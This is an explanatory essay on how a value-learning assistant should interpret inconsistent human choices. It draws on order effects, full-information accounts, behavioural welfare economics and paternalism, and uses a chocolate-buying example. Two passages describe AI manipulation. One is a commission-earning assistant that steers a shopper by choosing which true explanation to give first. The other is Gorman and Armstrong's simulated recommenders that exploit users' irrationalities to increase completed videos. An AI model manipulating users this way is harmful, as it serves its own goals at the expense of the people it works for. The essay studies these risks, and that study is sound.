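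Ruth's case could work the same way. She may always value family traditions and always dislike manipulative advertising, but give more weight to one or the other depending on which explanation comes first. An assistant could then learn both attitudes reliably and still not know what to order.

### Philosophers and the runaway boxcar

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether training and careful thought protect people from order effects. Their 2015 paper, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

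Each participant judged two ways of saving five people from a runaway boxcar. One was Switch, in which somebody diverts the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. The other was either Push, in which somebody shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which somebody pulls a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad), with 4 as neutral.

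| Case | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |

The average rating of Switch moved from the good side of neutral to slightly bad. People who had just condemned pushing or dropping somebody seem to have felt that they should judge the switch by the same standard. Respondents rated Push and Switch the same 45% of the time when Push came first and 24% of the time when Switch came first. Even-handedness could explain this too, though Schwitzgebel and Cushman assume that philosophers wouldn't accept the order of two cases as a good reason to change their minds.

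Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering, and the instructions encouraged them to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order affected them just as much. The philosophers were no less susceptible than the other academics. Familiarity with such cases, claimed expertise and a previously stable opinion made no detectable difference. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 56% rated the two actions equally when the cases came in one order and 26% when they came in the other. According to the Daily Nous guest post *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers.

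The experiment shows that a learner shouldn't rely on a short pause, a request to think carefully or an expert rater to remove the problem, although people can do better than a minute or two of reflection on an imaginary boxcar.

The evidence is mixed on whether general principles are more stable than judgements about particular cases. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), the order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers endorsed afterwards. For example, the doctrine of double effect holds that harming somebody as a means of saving others is worse than harming them as a side effect. Philosophers endorsed it 62% of the time after one order and 46% after the other. In the 2015 study, the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect didn't replicate. However, seeing Push rather than Drop did affect the philosophers' views on whether harming somebody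 face to face is better or worse than harming them impersonally.

### Correcting a model's explanations

Order made much less difference in a task with checkable answers. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025) showed people blurred photographs, each with a box marking where an AI model had supposedly found a face. The box was the model's explanation for deciding that the photograph contained one. People had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The model was fictitious, so the researchers could control when it made mistakes.

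In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 photographs, and the box was right in 60% of them. For one group, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second. For another it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the third it stayed at 60%. The researchers scored people by how much of the true face area their final box covered:

| Measure | Model improves | Model stays the same | Model gets worse |
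|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all photographs | 76% | 75% | 76% |
| Overlap with the model's wrong box, easy photographs | 14% | 15% | 13% |
| Overlap with the model's wrong box, difficult photographs | 19% | 24% | 24% |

The clearest order effect is in the bottom row. People who saw many mistakes early were less likely to accept the model's wrong boxes when the face was hard to find. The difference is only 5 percentage points, but that is about half a standard deviation between participants. Their answers to a questionnaire about trust in the model didn't differ from those of other participants, so they may not have noticed the effect.

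In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions and believed that the researchers had updated the model in between. How often the model was right in the first session varied across three groups, but the second session was identical for everyone. Average accuracy in the second session was 78% in all three groups, and overlap with the model's boxes was 61% to 63%. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people reset their expectations when they hear about an update.

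These results are good news for developers who ask people to correct a model's explanations, but they have little bearing on Ruth's case. The researchers can look up a face's position, so anything that moves people away from it is a mistake, and people can correct themselves by looking at the photograph. Ruth has nothing comparable to help her return to the right view of her chocolate. The experiments also varied the timing of the model's mistakes, whereas Ruth hears the same true explanations in a different order.

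### Would full information settle it?

Ruth has heard only two explanations, and perhaps her answer would no longer depend on the order in which she heard them if she knew everything relevant. Several philosophers define a person's good in roughly this way, as what the person would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. These are called full-information accounts, and Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy belongs to this family. Peter Railton proposed another version in 1986, in which a person's good is what their fully informed self, acting as an adviser, would want their actual, less informed self to want.

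David Sobel objected in 1994 that the informed self would have to know what very different lives are like. Written reports may not be enough, because some experiences make sense only to people who have had them. But if the informed self tries the lives one after another, the earlier ones affect how it experiences the later ones. Somebody who has lived in a modern city can't experience an Amish life the way a person who has known nothing else does. Sobel also considered wiping the person's memory after each life and restoring it all at the end. He saw no reason to expect a person who suddenly remembers many incompatible lives to judge them all reliably from a single point of view.

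Connie Rosati made a related argument in 1995. People's personalities affect how they take in information, and that information changes their personalities, so learning things in a different order could turn the same person into a different fully informed person. Suppose somebody tries living in the city first, comes to love variety, and then finds village life dull. If they had tried the village first, they would have come to love quiet and found the city unbearable. Both versions have had the same experiences, and each can reasonably claim to speak for the original person. Rosati also asked why the original person should defer to somebody so different.

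One reply is that order won't matter for most practical questions. Railton's example is a dehydrated traveller called Lonnie, who craves milk but would recover faster on clear fluids. Any informed version of Lonnie would want him to drink the clear fluids, whether he learned about dehydration or milk first. The objections are strongest for choices between whole ways of life.

Defenders can also imagine an adviser with a much larger mind than ours, who could understand every life without living them in sequence. That removes the problem of order but makes Rosati's question about authority harder to answer, because such an adviser would have even less in common with the person being advised.

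A more modest defence is to accept that the informed versions of a person sometimes disagree, and that neither option is then better for that person. Defenders could also let the versions bargain, much like the parliament Nick Bostrom proposed in 2009, in which someone unsure which moral theory is right imagines delegates from each theory. But somebody would have to decide how many seats each version gets.

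The modest defence seems the most plausible, since it keeps the account for cases like Lonnie's and treats some others as cases the account can't resolve.

### Underdefined and manipulable values

Armstrong thinks it is a mistake to look for the real answer behind two answers that depend on which explanation comes first. In *Defining the ways human values are messy* (2018), he calls a value *underdefined* when a person has no strong opinion and their answer can change greatly with the phrasing or with the category they put the choice in. One of his examples is international press freedom. He calls values *contradictory* when a person holds two firm opinions that conflict. He sees no sharp line between the two, since an underdefined value becomes contradictory as the person's opinions grow stronger. Ruth's preference for the bar is underdefined if she has only mild feelings about family traditions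 and advertising, and contradictory if she cares deeply about both.

Underdefined values are easy to manipulate, in Armstrong's sense that a capable person or an advanced AI could exploit weaknesses in human thinking to push those values in a chosen direction. Suppose Ruth's assistant earns a commission on the £3 bar. It only has to mention the birthdays first for her to endorse the purchase. Everything it tells her is true, so a rule against lying wouldn't stop it. The assistant doesn't need to plan this either. If its developers reward it for sales that customers say they approve of, trial and error will favour whichever order of explanations produces those sales.

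The problem will probably get worse as choices become less familiar. Armstrong notes that new technologies create situations where old values don't clearly apply, so people have to extend those values by analogy. Whoever chooses the analogy can then influence the result.

A reader of Armstrong's post, zulupineapple, disagreed with this diagnosis and argued that people seem to have messy values largely because they are bad at predicting and evaluating consequences. Someone who could live for a while in the world where they chose A and then in the world where they chose B would have a firmer preference that others would find harder to manipulate. The reader's example is a person who values food over their weight, gains weight, develops health problems and changes their mind. This change is not irrational, because the person has learned something.

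This is surely right about many changeable preferences, and a learner can test for it. It could let some people live with A first and others with B first, then compare their final preferences. If the groups converge, the original disagreement was mostly about consequences, and better foresight would have settled it. Otherwise, foresight isn't enough, and the reader's proposal faces Sobel's problem about the order of the lives. Foresight wouldn't help Ruth much, because she already knows how both bars taste. She is unsure whether a tradition still counts if an advertising campaign helped to start it.

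### Five rules for Ruth's next order

The assistant still has to place an order. Suppose Ruth would pay £3.00 extra for the expensive bar if she hears about the birthdays first, and £1.20 extra if she hears about the advertisements first. The bar actually costs £2.00 more.

| Rule | What the assistant orders |
|---|---|
| Average over orders | The £3 bar, by a margin of 10p |
| Act only on what survives every order | No verdict at the present price |
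| Show Ruth her own order-dependence | Whatever she then chooses |
| Defer to her higher-order preferences | Depends on which ones she has |
| Leave the matter undecided | Either bar, without recording a preference |

Averaging gives £2.10 as Ruth's extra value for the bar. The rule always produces an answer, but the answer depends on how the assistant divides up the facts. Suppose the assistant splits the advertising into television commercials and posters, and Ruth's verdict still depends on whether she hears about birthdays or advertising first. The three explanations have six possible orders, and four of them start with advertising. The average falls to £1.80, so the assistant should order the £1 bar, although the facts haven't changed. Splitting the birthdays into two explanations instead would raise the average to £2.40.

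An assistant can avoid this kind of accounting by keeping only the verdicts that hold in every order. With the £1 bar's price unchanged, Ruth would buy the other bar in either order if it cost less than £2.20, and in neither order if it cost more than £4. Between those prices her verdict depends on the order, so the rule gives no answer. Nobody gains by choosing a convenient order under this rule, but somebody can still manipulate the result by choosing which explanations to include. An assistant that left out the advertisements would probably find that Ruth endorses the £3 bar in every order. The assistant would also have to predict most of the verdicts, since ten explanations can be given in more than 3.6 million orders and Ruth can hear them in only one.

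The assistant could instead tell Ruth that she would probably have decided differently if it had mentioned the advertisements first. This trusts her to judge her own reactions, and it exposes an assistant that has been choosing the order to serve its own goals. Cornell students removed many of their inconsistencies when they saw their choices side by side, which suggests that telling her might help. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants remained just as sensitive to order after considering other versions of a case, although nobody showed them how the order had affected their own answers.

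The disclosure also has to mention one of the verdicts first. A developer could test whether this matters by giving the disclosure to two groups, with the verdicts in a different order for each. If both groups reach the same view, the disclosure has resolved the conflict. If they don't, people's views of the conflict also depend on order, and telling them so may not remove the effect.

Higher-order preferences could break the tie. If Ruth has long tried to stop advertisers from influencing what she buys, the assistant has a reason to order the £1 bar. If she has told it to protect family traditions, it has a reason to order the other bar. The assistant should look for preferences she expressed before it explained anything, because the explanations may change her principles as well as her choice. Many people will have no such preference about chocolate, or will have both.

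If none of this produces a stable answer, the most accurate description of Ruth leaves the matter undecided. The assistant would record a range of £1.20 to £3.00 for her extra value, where the other rules might record a single figure, and it wouldn't treat her next purchase as settling the question. It still has to choose which bar to order, though. Continuing to order the £3 bar favours the advertisers, and switching to the £1 bar overrides a habit that Ruth might have defended.

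These rules work better in combination. The assistant can act without asking when every order of the explanations it can predict leads to the same verdict. At £3, it should check for an earlier instruction from Ruth and, if it finds none, tell her both explanations and how their order affects the verdict. If she still cannot decide, it can alternate between the bars or let her pick in the shop, because another week with either bar will do her little harm.

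## Deciding what counts as a mistake, and the cost of getting it wrong

Ruth's assistant had to decide which of her answers to count. Economists have faced the same decision for decades, because they judge a tax or a pension rule partly by whether people get what they would choose. When people choose differently in different circumstances, economists need a rule for deciding which choices to ignore.

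### Setting suspect choices aside

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, start with a rule that counts every choice. Option x is better for a person than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. If a shopper buys the £3 chocolate bar when the gift-box sign is up and the £1 bar when it isn't, the rule doesn't rank those two bars. It can still rank both above a £5 bar that the shopper never buys when either is on the shelf. Bernheim and Rangel proved that such rankings never form a cycle, and that no rule can rank more pairs without sometimes overruling a choice.

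To apply the rule, an analyst has to separate the options from the circumstances. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that someone else makes the choice. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time of the choice belongs to the circumstances, because its meaning changes when someone else chooses. The test works well on Armstrong's film scenes. The nuts belong to the option because they stay in the bar if an assistant orders it, and the wheel belongs to the circumstances because it matters only to a person who watched it spin. The rude seller is harder to classify, because a customer who dislikes talking to the seller loses that objection when an assistant does the buying, but one who doesn't want a rude person to have the money keeps it. Bernheim and Rangel accept that analysts will draw this line in different places.

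The rule settles more cases if the economist first removes suspect choices, which Bernheim and Rangel define as choices made by someone who has misperceived the options. The person may have overlooked some of them, forgotten a relevant fact or forecast the consequences badly. Evidence of the misperception has to come from outside the choices. Suppose somebody picks x when the options are read aloud, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, the choice of x is the better guide. American visitors to Britain also make a suspect choice when they look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. On this account, a *mistake* is a suspect choice that conflicts with the person's choices in situations that aren't suspect.

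Bernheim and Rangel argue that we can't generally settle which choice should count by asking the person. Suppose somebody picks fruit when choosing a day ahead and cake when choosing on the spot. If they say a day ahead that the fruit should count, that answer is also a choice made at a distance, so it can't show whether distance makes for better choices. Asking which answers to trust would raise the same problem, as would every further question. This is a fair objection to the endorsement test, which assumes that a person's second thoughts have authority. Bernheim and Rangel do accept one kind of second thought as evidence, a person's report that they neglected or misunderstood some information.

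Counting choices and following the majority doesn't work either. The count depends on how finely the economist divides the circumstances, and a rare circumstance may be the only one in which the person understands the options.

### Failing to understand and failing to choose well

*When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) replaces "mistake" with a broader term, *improvable*. A choice is improvable if a helper with the same information, full knowledge of what the person wants and a perfect ability to find the best option would choose differently. The shopper who skipped a comparison worth 10p because it would have taken 15p worth of effort made no mistake, but the choice was improvable because an assistant can compare the bars with almost no effort.

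Choices can go wrong in three ways. In a *characterisation failure*, the person misunderstands what the options are or what they lead to. In an *optimisation failure*, the person understands the options but doesn't pick the best one by their own standards. In a *judgement failure*, the person pursues the wrong goal. Bernheim and colleagues doubt that anybody can prove a judgement failure. Critics who say that people care too little about their health when they buy sugary drinks usually mean that people don't know the risks or don't think about them. If somebody knows all the consequences and still thinks the drink is worth it, no further fact will show they are wrong.

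The researchers then tested three ways of detecting improvable choices, in experiments with more than 4,000 people. In the main experiment, people chose between a sure amount and a chance of winning $30. Half the time the sure amount was $1 more than the gamble paid on average, and half the time it was $1 less. Someone who cared only about the average would therefore take the sure amount half the time, but people took it about three-quarters of the time. The tests disagreed about whether this caution was improvable:

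| Test | Result | Verdict on the caution |
|---|---|---|
| People write down the chances and prizes | They took the sure amount 75% of the time if they got these right and 67% if they got any wrong | Not improvable |
| People rate their confidence from 0 to 100 | They took the sure amount 43% of the time when confidence was below 50 and 78% otherwise | Not improvable, though a lack of caution is |
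| People make similar choices with no risk, where one option is plainly worth more | They picked the option that needed no arithmetic 64% of the time, when 50% would have been correct | Improvable |

Low confidence was a poor sign of a mistake. People often reported it because a gamble might turn out badly, or because they found the options almost equally good. The third test was misleading because some people thought the riskless options involved risk. Among people who understood the task, most of the resemblance between the two patterns disappeared.

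The test of understanding is the most trustworthy, but it misses many mistakes. In the riskless task, a quarter of the plainly wrong choices came from people who had written down every payment correctly. A value learner can use such a test to discount the choices of people who fail it, but it shouldn't treat everyone who passes as having chosen well.

### A rational agent inside the person

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would choose if they made no errors of reasoning. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Nobody has shown that such an agent exists or explained how it would reason.

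Infante and colleagues take their main example from *Nudge* (2008), in which Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe a cafeteria where customers tend to choose whatever is prominently displayed. Thaler and Sunstein want to help people choose as they would with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called Joe, who takes cake if the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit if the fruit is. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations.

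SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. But there may be no formula for weighing health against enjoyment, in which case he can't settle the choice by reasoning. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front of the display, and he breaks no rule of good reasoning if he takes it. If so, Joe's choices can depend on the display without being mistakes.

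An experiment with coffee mugs raises a similar difficulty. Students who already owned a mug valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The gap looks irrational, but we can't tell from it which price is wrong. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easier to judge. If two suppliers sell identical electricity, a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has almost certainly made a mistake.

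They include Bernheim and Rangel's approach in their criticism because it purifies the data by removing suspect choices. The criticism seems weaker there, since Bernheim and Rangel make no claim about what a person truly prefers and leave any conflict among the remaining choices unresolved. It applies much more strongly to an assistant that always reports a single corrected preference.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman defended a limited form of purification. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, Hausman argued, we can infer without imagining an agent inside him that he prefers fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in "On the Econ within", replied that Joe's regrets depend on his surroundings too. In front of a mirror he regrets the cake, but in the cafeteria he might regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking which situation shows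 his true self doesn't help if his idea of his true self also changes with the situation.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* offers a different defence, based on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how the person reasons). This removes the need for a hidden reasoner. However, Joe's attitudes would fit together whether he always took the fruit or always took the cake, so an assistant can't work out which to serve from coherence alone. Bernheim's *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021) also answers Sugden's criticisms and points out limitations of Sugden's alternative, which is to judge policies by the opportunities they give people.

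### How Savage corrected himself

Leonard Savage himself made the Allais choices, which violate his own sure-thing principle. According to the reconstruction in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020), Allais showed him the two pairs of gambles over lunch at a Paris conference in May 1952. Savage preferred the certain fortune (A) to the gamble B, and the long shot at a larger prize (D) to C. He later decided that preferring D to C had been an error.

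To get there, Savage pictured the gambles as drawing one of 100 numbered tickets and considered only tickets 1 to 11, where C and D differ. On those tickets, C guarantees the smaller prize while D gives ten chances in eleven of the larger one, and he found that he preferred the guarantee. He then applied the sure-thing principle and concluded that he preferred C overall, which left him with two contradictory preferences. Dietrich and colleagues think no step of reasoning removed the old one, and that Savage found he no longer held it, although he still felt its attraction.

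It is hard to say what Savage's error was. At lunch he knew every prize and probability, and he didn't give in to temptation. He only pictured the problem differently than he did later. He approved of picturing it as lottery tickets, which suited his own theory, so he trusted the preference he formed that way. Another person could follow the same steps, notice the same contradiction and drop the new preference instead.

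Savage's own example has the same gap. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, raising the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. He then realises that if he already owned the car, he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio. Savage calls the temptation an error but doesn't explain why the man should think about the radio separately from the car.

Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage's correction was coherent but gives no support to economists who correct other people's choices. An assistant working for Savage could use the ticket picture because he endorsed it, but his endorsement would not justify using it for anyone else. In the Osnabrück experiment, only about half of the people who had violated the principle came to accept it after reading Savage's argument.

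### The charge of paternalism

Calling a choice a mistake makes it easier to justify interfering with it. Infante and colleagues compare this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child wants a real pleasure and isn't making a mistake, so the parent has to admit to overruling them. A planner who describes an adult's choice as a mistake can claim to be helping that adult get what they want.

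*Paternalism after behavioral economics* divides the debate into three camps. Coercive paternalists think that evidence of human irrationality strengthens the case for bans and mandates. Libertarian paternalists prefer nudges, such as warnings and automatic enrolment, which leave people free to choose. Antipaternalists would at most help people become better at choosing. A shopping assistant following these approaches could, respectively, refuse to buy the £3 bar, put the £1 bar in the basket unless the shopper objects, or tell the shopper about the gift-box sign and then buy whichever bar the shopper chooses.

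Bernheim and Rangel allow for paternalism when almost all of a person's choices are suspect, as with severe dementia. They suggest relying on the choices of similar people whose thinking is unimpaired. For everyone else, Bernheim and colleagues think overruling a free choice requires a high standard of proof. That standard seems right for a value learner too, especially one that makes the same correction for millions of people.

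### A recommender that knows people's weaknesses

A learner that can identify biases can also exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video relate to what the user values, such as genre and storyline. Another five relate to the user's irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The chance that the user finishes the video is:

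exp(−V² − B²)

V measures how far the video is from what the user values, and B measures how far it is from the tricks that work best on the user. Only V affects how much the user benefits. Watching is worth 10 − 100V² to the user, and doing something else is worth 0.

Suppose one video has V² = 0.05 and B² = 0.8, and another has V² = 0.2 and B² = 0.05. The user has a 43% chance of finishing the first and would gain 5 from it. They have a 78% chance of finishing the second and would lose 10. A system that optimizes for finished videos will recommend the second.

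Gorman and Armstrong compared four levels of knowledge, and added an aligned system that always picks the video the user would value most. They averaged the results over 150 simulated users:

| What the system knows at the start | What it aims for | Videos finished | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Finished videos | Under 40% at first, then rising | Negative |
| The user's values | Finished videos | More than for a system that knows nothing, fewer than for one that knows both | Negative, but the smallest loss at first |
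| The user's irrationalities | Finished videos | The same as for a system that knows the values | Negative, with the largest loss at first |
| Both, and so the user's behaviour | Finished videos | About 77% | About −2.4 |
| The user's values | The user's benefit | About 46% | About +3 |

As the less informed systems learned more, their results all moved towards those of the system that knew everything. The one that began with the user's values became more harmful as it discovered the user's irrationalities.

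Gorman and Armstrong conclude that knowledge of irrationalities is more dangerous than knowledge of values, and that an AI should learn values directly instead of learning biases and deducing values from behaviour. The simulation supports the first claim largely because it was set up so that tricks never benefit the user. The difference between −2.4 and +3 also comes more from the systems' aims than from their knowledge. The second claim is good advice when somebody can tell the AI what people value. A learner that has only choice data needs some account of biases. Without one, it will treat every finished video as something the user wanted, and so have much the same aim as the harmful recommenders.

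### Two opposite errors

The harmful recommenders show what happens when a learner mistakes a bias for a preference and optimises for it. The error tends to confirm itself, because users finish more videos and the learner becomes more certain that they like cliffhangers. The users may never notice what they are missing.

A learner can also mistake a real preference for a bias and override it. Suppose an assistant decides that the shopper's taste for the £3 bar comes from the gift-box sign and stops buying the bar. The shopper will probably notice and complain. But if the assistant treats the complaint as another effect of the sign, the shopper has no way to correct the assistant, and future receipts will contain no £3 bars as evidence of the mistake.

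Bernheim and colleagues worry more about wrongly discounting good choices than about missing bad ones, partly because an economist can combine several tests that each miss some errors. What a value learner does after discounting a choice also matters. If it only leaves a suspicious purchase out of its data, it can still learn from other purchases. But to order a different bar, it needs evidence that the shopper would prefer that bar, and doubts about the original purchase don't provide it.

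### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A shopper buys the £3 bar beside the gift-box sign. Both bars contain palm oil. The assistant considers four explanations: the shopper picked up the wrong bar, mistakenly believes that the £3 bar has no palm oil, was swayed by the sign in a way they would reject, or prefers the taste. The assistant should order the £3 bar only if the last explanation is correct.

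The assistant then sees the shopper buy the £3 bar again the next week. It tells the shopper about the palm oil, and they buy the bar a third time. Finally, the assistant explains that the sign may be influencing them, and they ask to keep the £3 bar.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of buying it again | Chance of buying it after the palm oil correction | Chance of keeping it after hearing about the sign | Final probability |
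|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 10% | 5% | 5% | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| False belief | 20% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 4% |
| Bias | 30% | 80% | 80% | 30% | 16% |
| Taste | 40% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 80% |

For each explanation, the assistant multiplies the starting probability by the three chances, then scales the four results to add up to 100%. The repeat purchase lowers the probability of a slip from 10% to 0.6%. The correction lowers the probability of a false belief from 23% to 3%, after which taste is at 61% and bias at 36%. The shopper's answer about the sign then raises taste to 80%.

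Whether the assistant should have asked that last question depends on how much a wrong order would cost the shopper. Suppose that ordering the wrong bar for the next ten weeks would cost £10, whichever bar it was, and that the question costs £1 in time and irritation. Before asking, there is a 39% chance that the £3 bar is wrong, so continuing to order it has an expected loss of £3.94. Switching to the £1 bar has an expected loss of £6.06. If the assistant asks and follows the answer, it will still order the wrong bar about 20% of the time, for an expected loss of £1.99. Adding the £1 for asking brings the total to £2.99, so the assistant should ask. If ten weeks of the wrong bar cost only £2, the assistant should not ask, because the expected loss from continuing to order the £3 bar would be 79p, less than the £1 cost of the question.

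Now suppose the assistant mentions that the £3 bar has more cocoa and that the sign may be influencing the shopper. Whatever the true explanation, 40% of shoppers give the answer that the fact about cocoa suggests. The rest answer as before.

| What the assistant does | Order doesn't matter | Order matters, cocoa first | Order matters, sign first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps ordering the £3 bar | £3.94 | £3.94 | £3.94 |
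| Switches to the £1 bar | £6.06 | £6.06 | £6.06 |
| Asks and follows the answer | £2.99 | £3.77 | £4.62 |

If the assistant mentions the sign first, asking is worse than not asking. Mentioning the cocoa first does better only because taste was already the most likely explanation. The answers are also less informative. A shopper who hears about the cocoa first and keeps the bar has a 70% chance of preferring its taste, compared with 80% if order didn't matter. One who hears about the sign first and gives up the bar has a 47% chance, compared with 19%.

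These figures are based on the assumption that each shopper has a settled taste that the question might reveal. Ruth may not have one, in which case the assistant needs a rule for combining her answers more than a better estimate.

The result also depends on the starting probabilities. A designer who began with bias at 60% and taste at 10% would end up with taste at only 36%. The assistant would then switch to the £1 bar, even though the shopper had bought the £3 bar three times and asked to keep it. Since behaviour alone can't show which starting probabilities are right, an assistant buying chocolate should do what the shopper asks, even when its calculation favours a different bar.

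### Matching the response to the imperfection

| Imperfection | Best test | What the value learner should do |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Offer the same choice several times | Average the choices, and assume a low β when there are only a few |
| Slip | Watch whether the person tries to undo the action | Follow the correction and make undoing easy |
| Limited attention or planning | Show the options side by side, or raise the stakes | Do the comparing for the person, and separate the value of an option from the effort of choosing it |
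| Limited self-control | Compare choices made in advance with choices made on the spot, then ask which the person stands by | Help with the person's own plans, for example by removing temptations when they ask |
| False belief | Correct the fact, check that the person accepts it, and let them choose again | Learn from the informed choice |
| Bias that the person rejects | Explain the pattern, let them choose again, and check weeks later | Discount choices made under that influence |
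| Endorsed bias | Explain the pattern, then check whether the person's reason for keeping it holds in other situations | Treat it as part of what the person wants |
| Unendorsed preference | Explain where the preference came from and ask whether the person accepts it | Stop encouraging it, but leave the person free to act on it |
| Order-dependent judgement | Give the explanations in different orders to randomly chosen groups | Tell the person how the order affects the answer, record a range, and favour actions that are easy to reverse |
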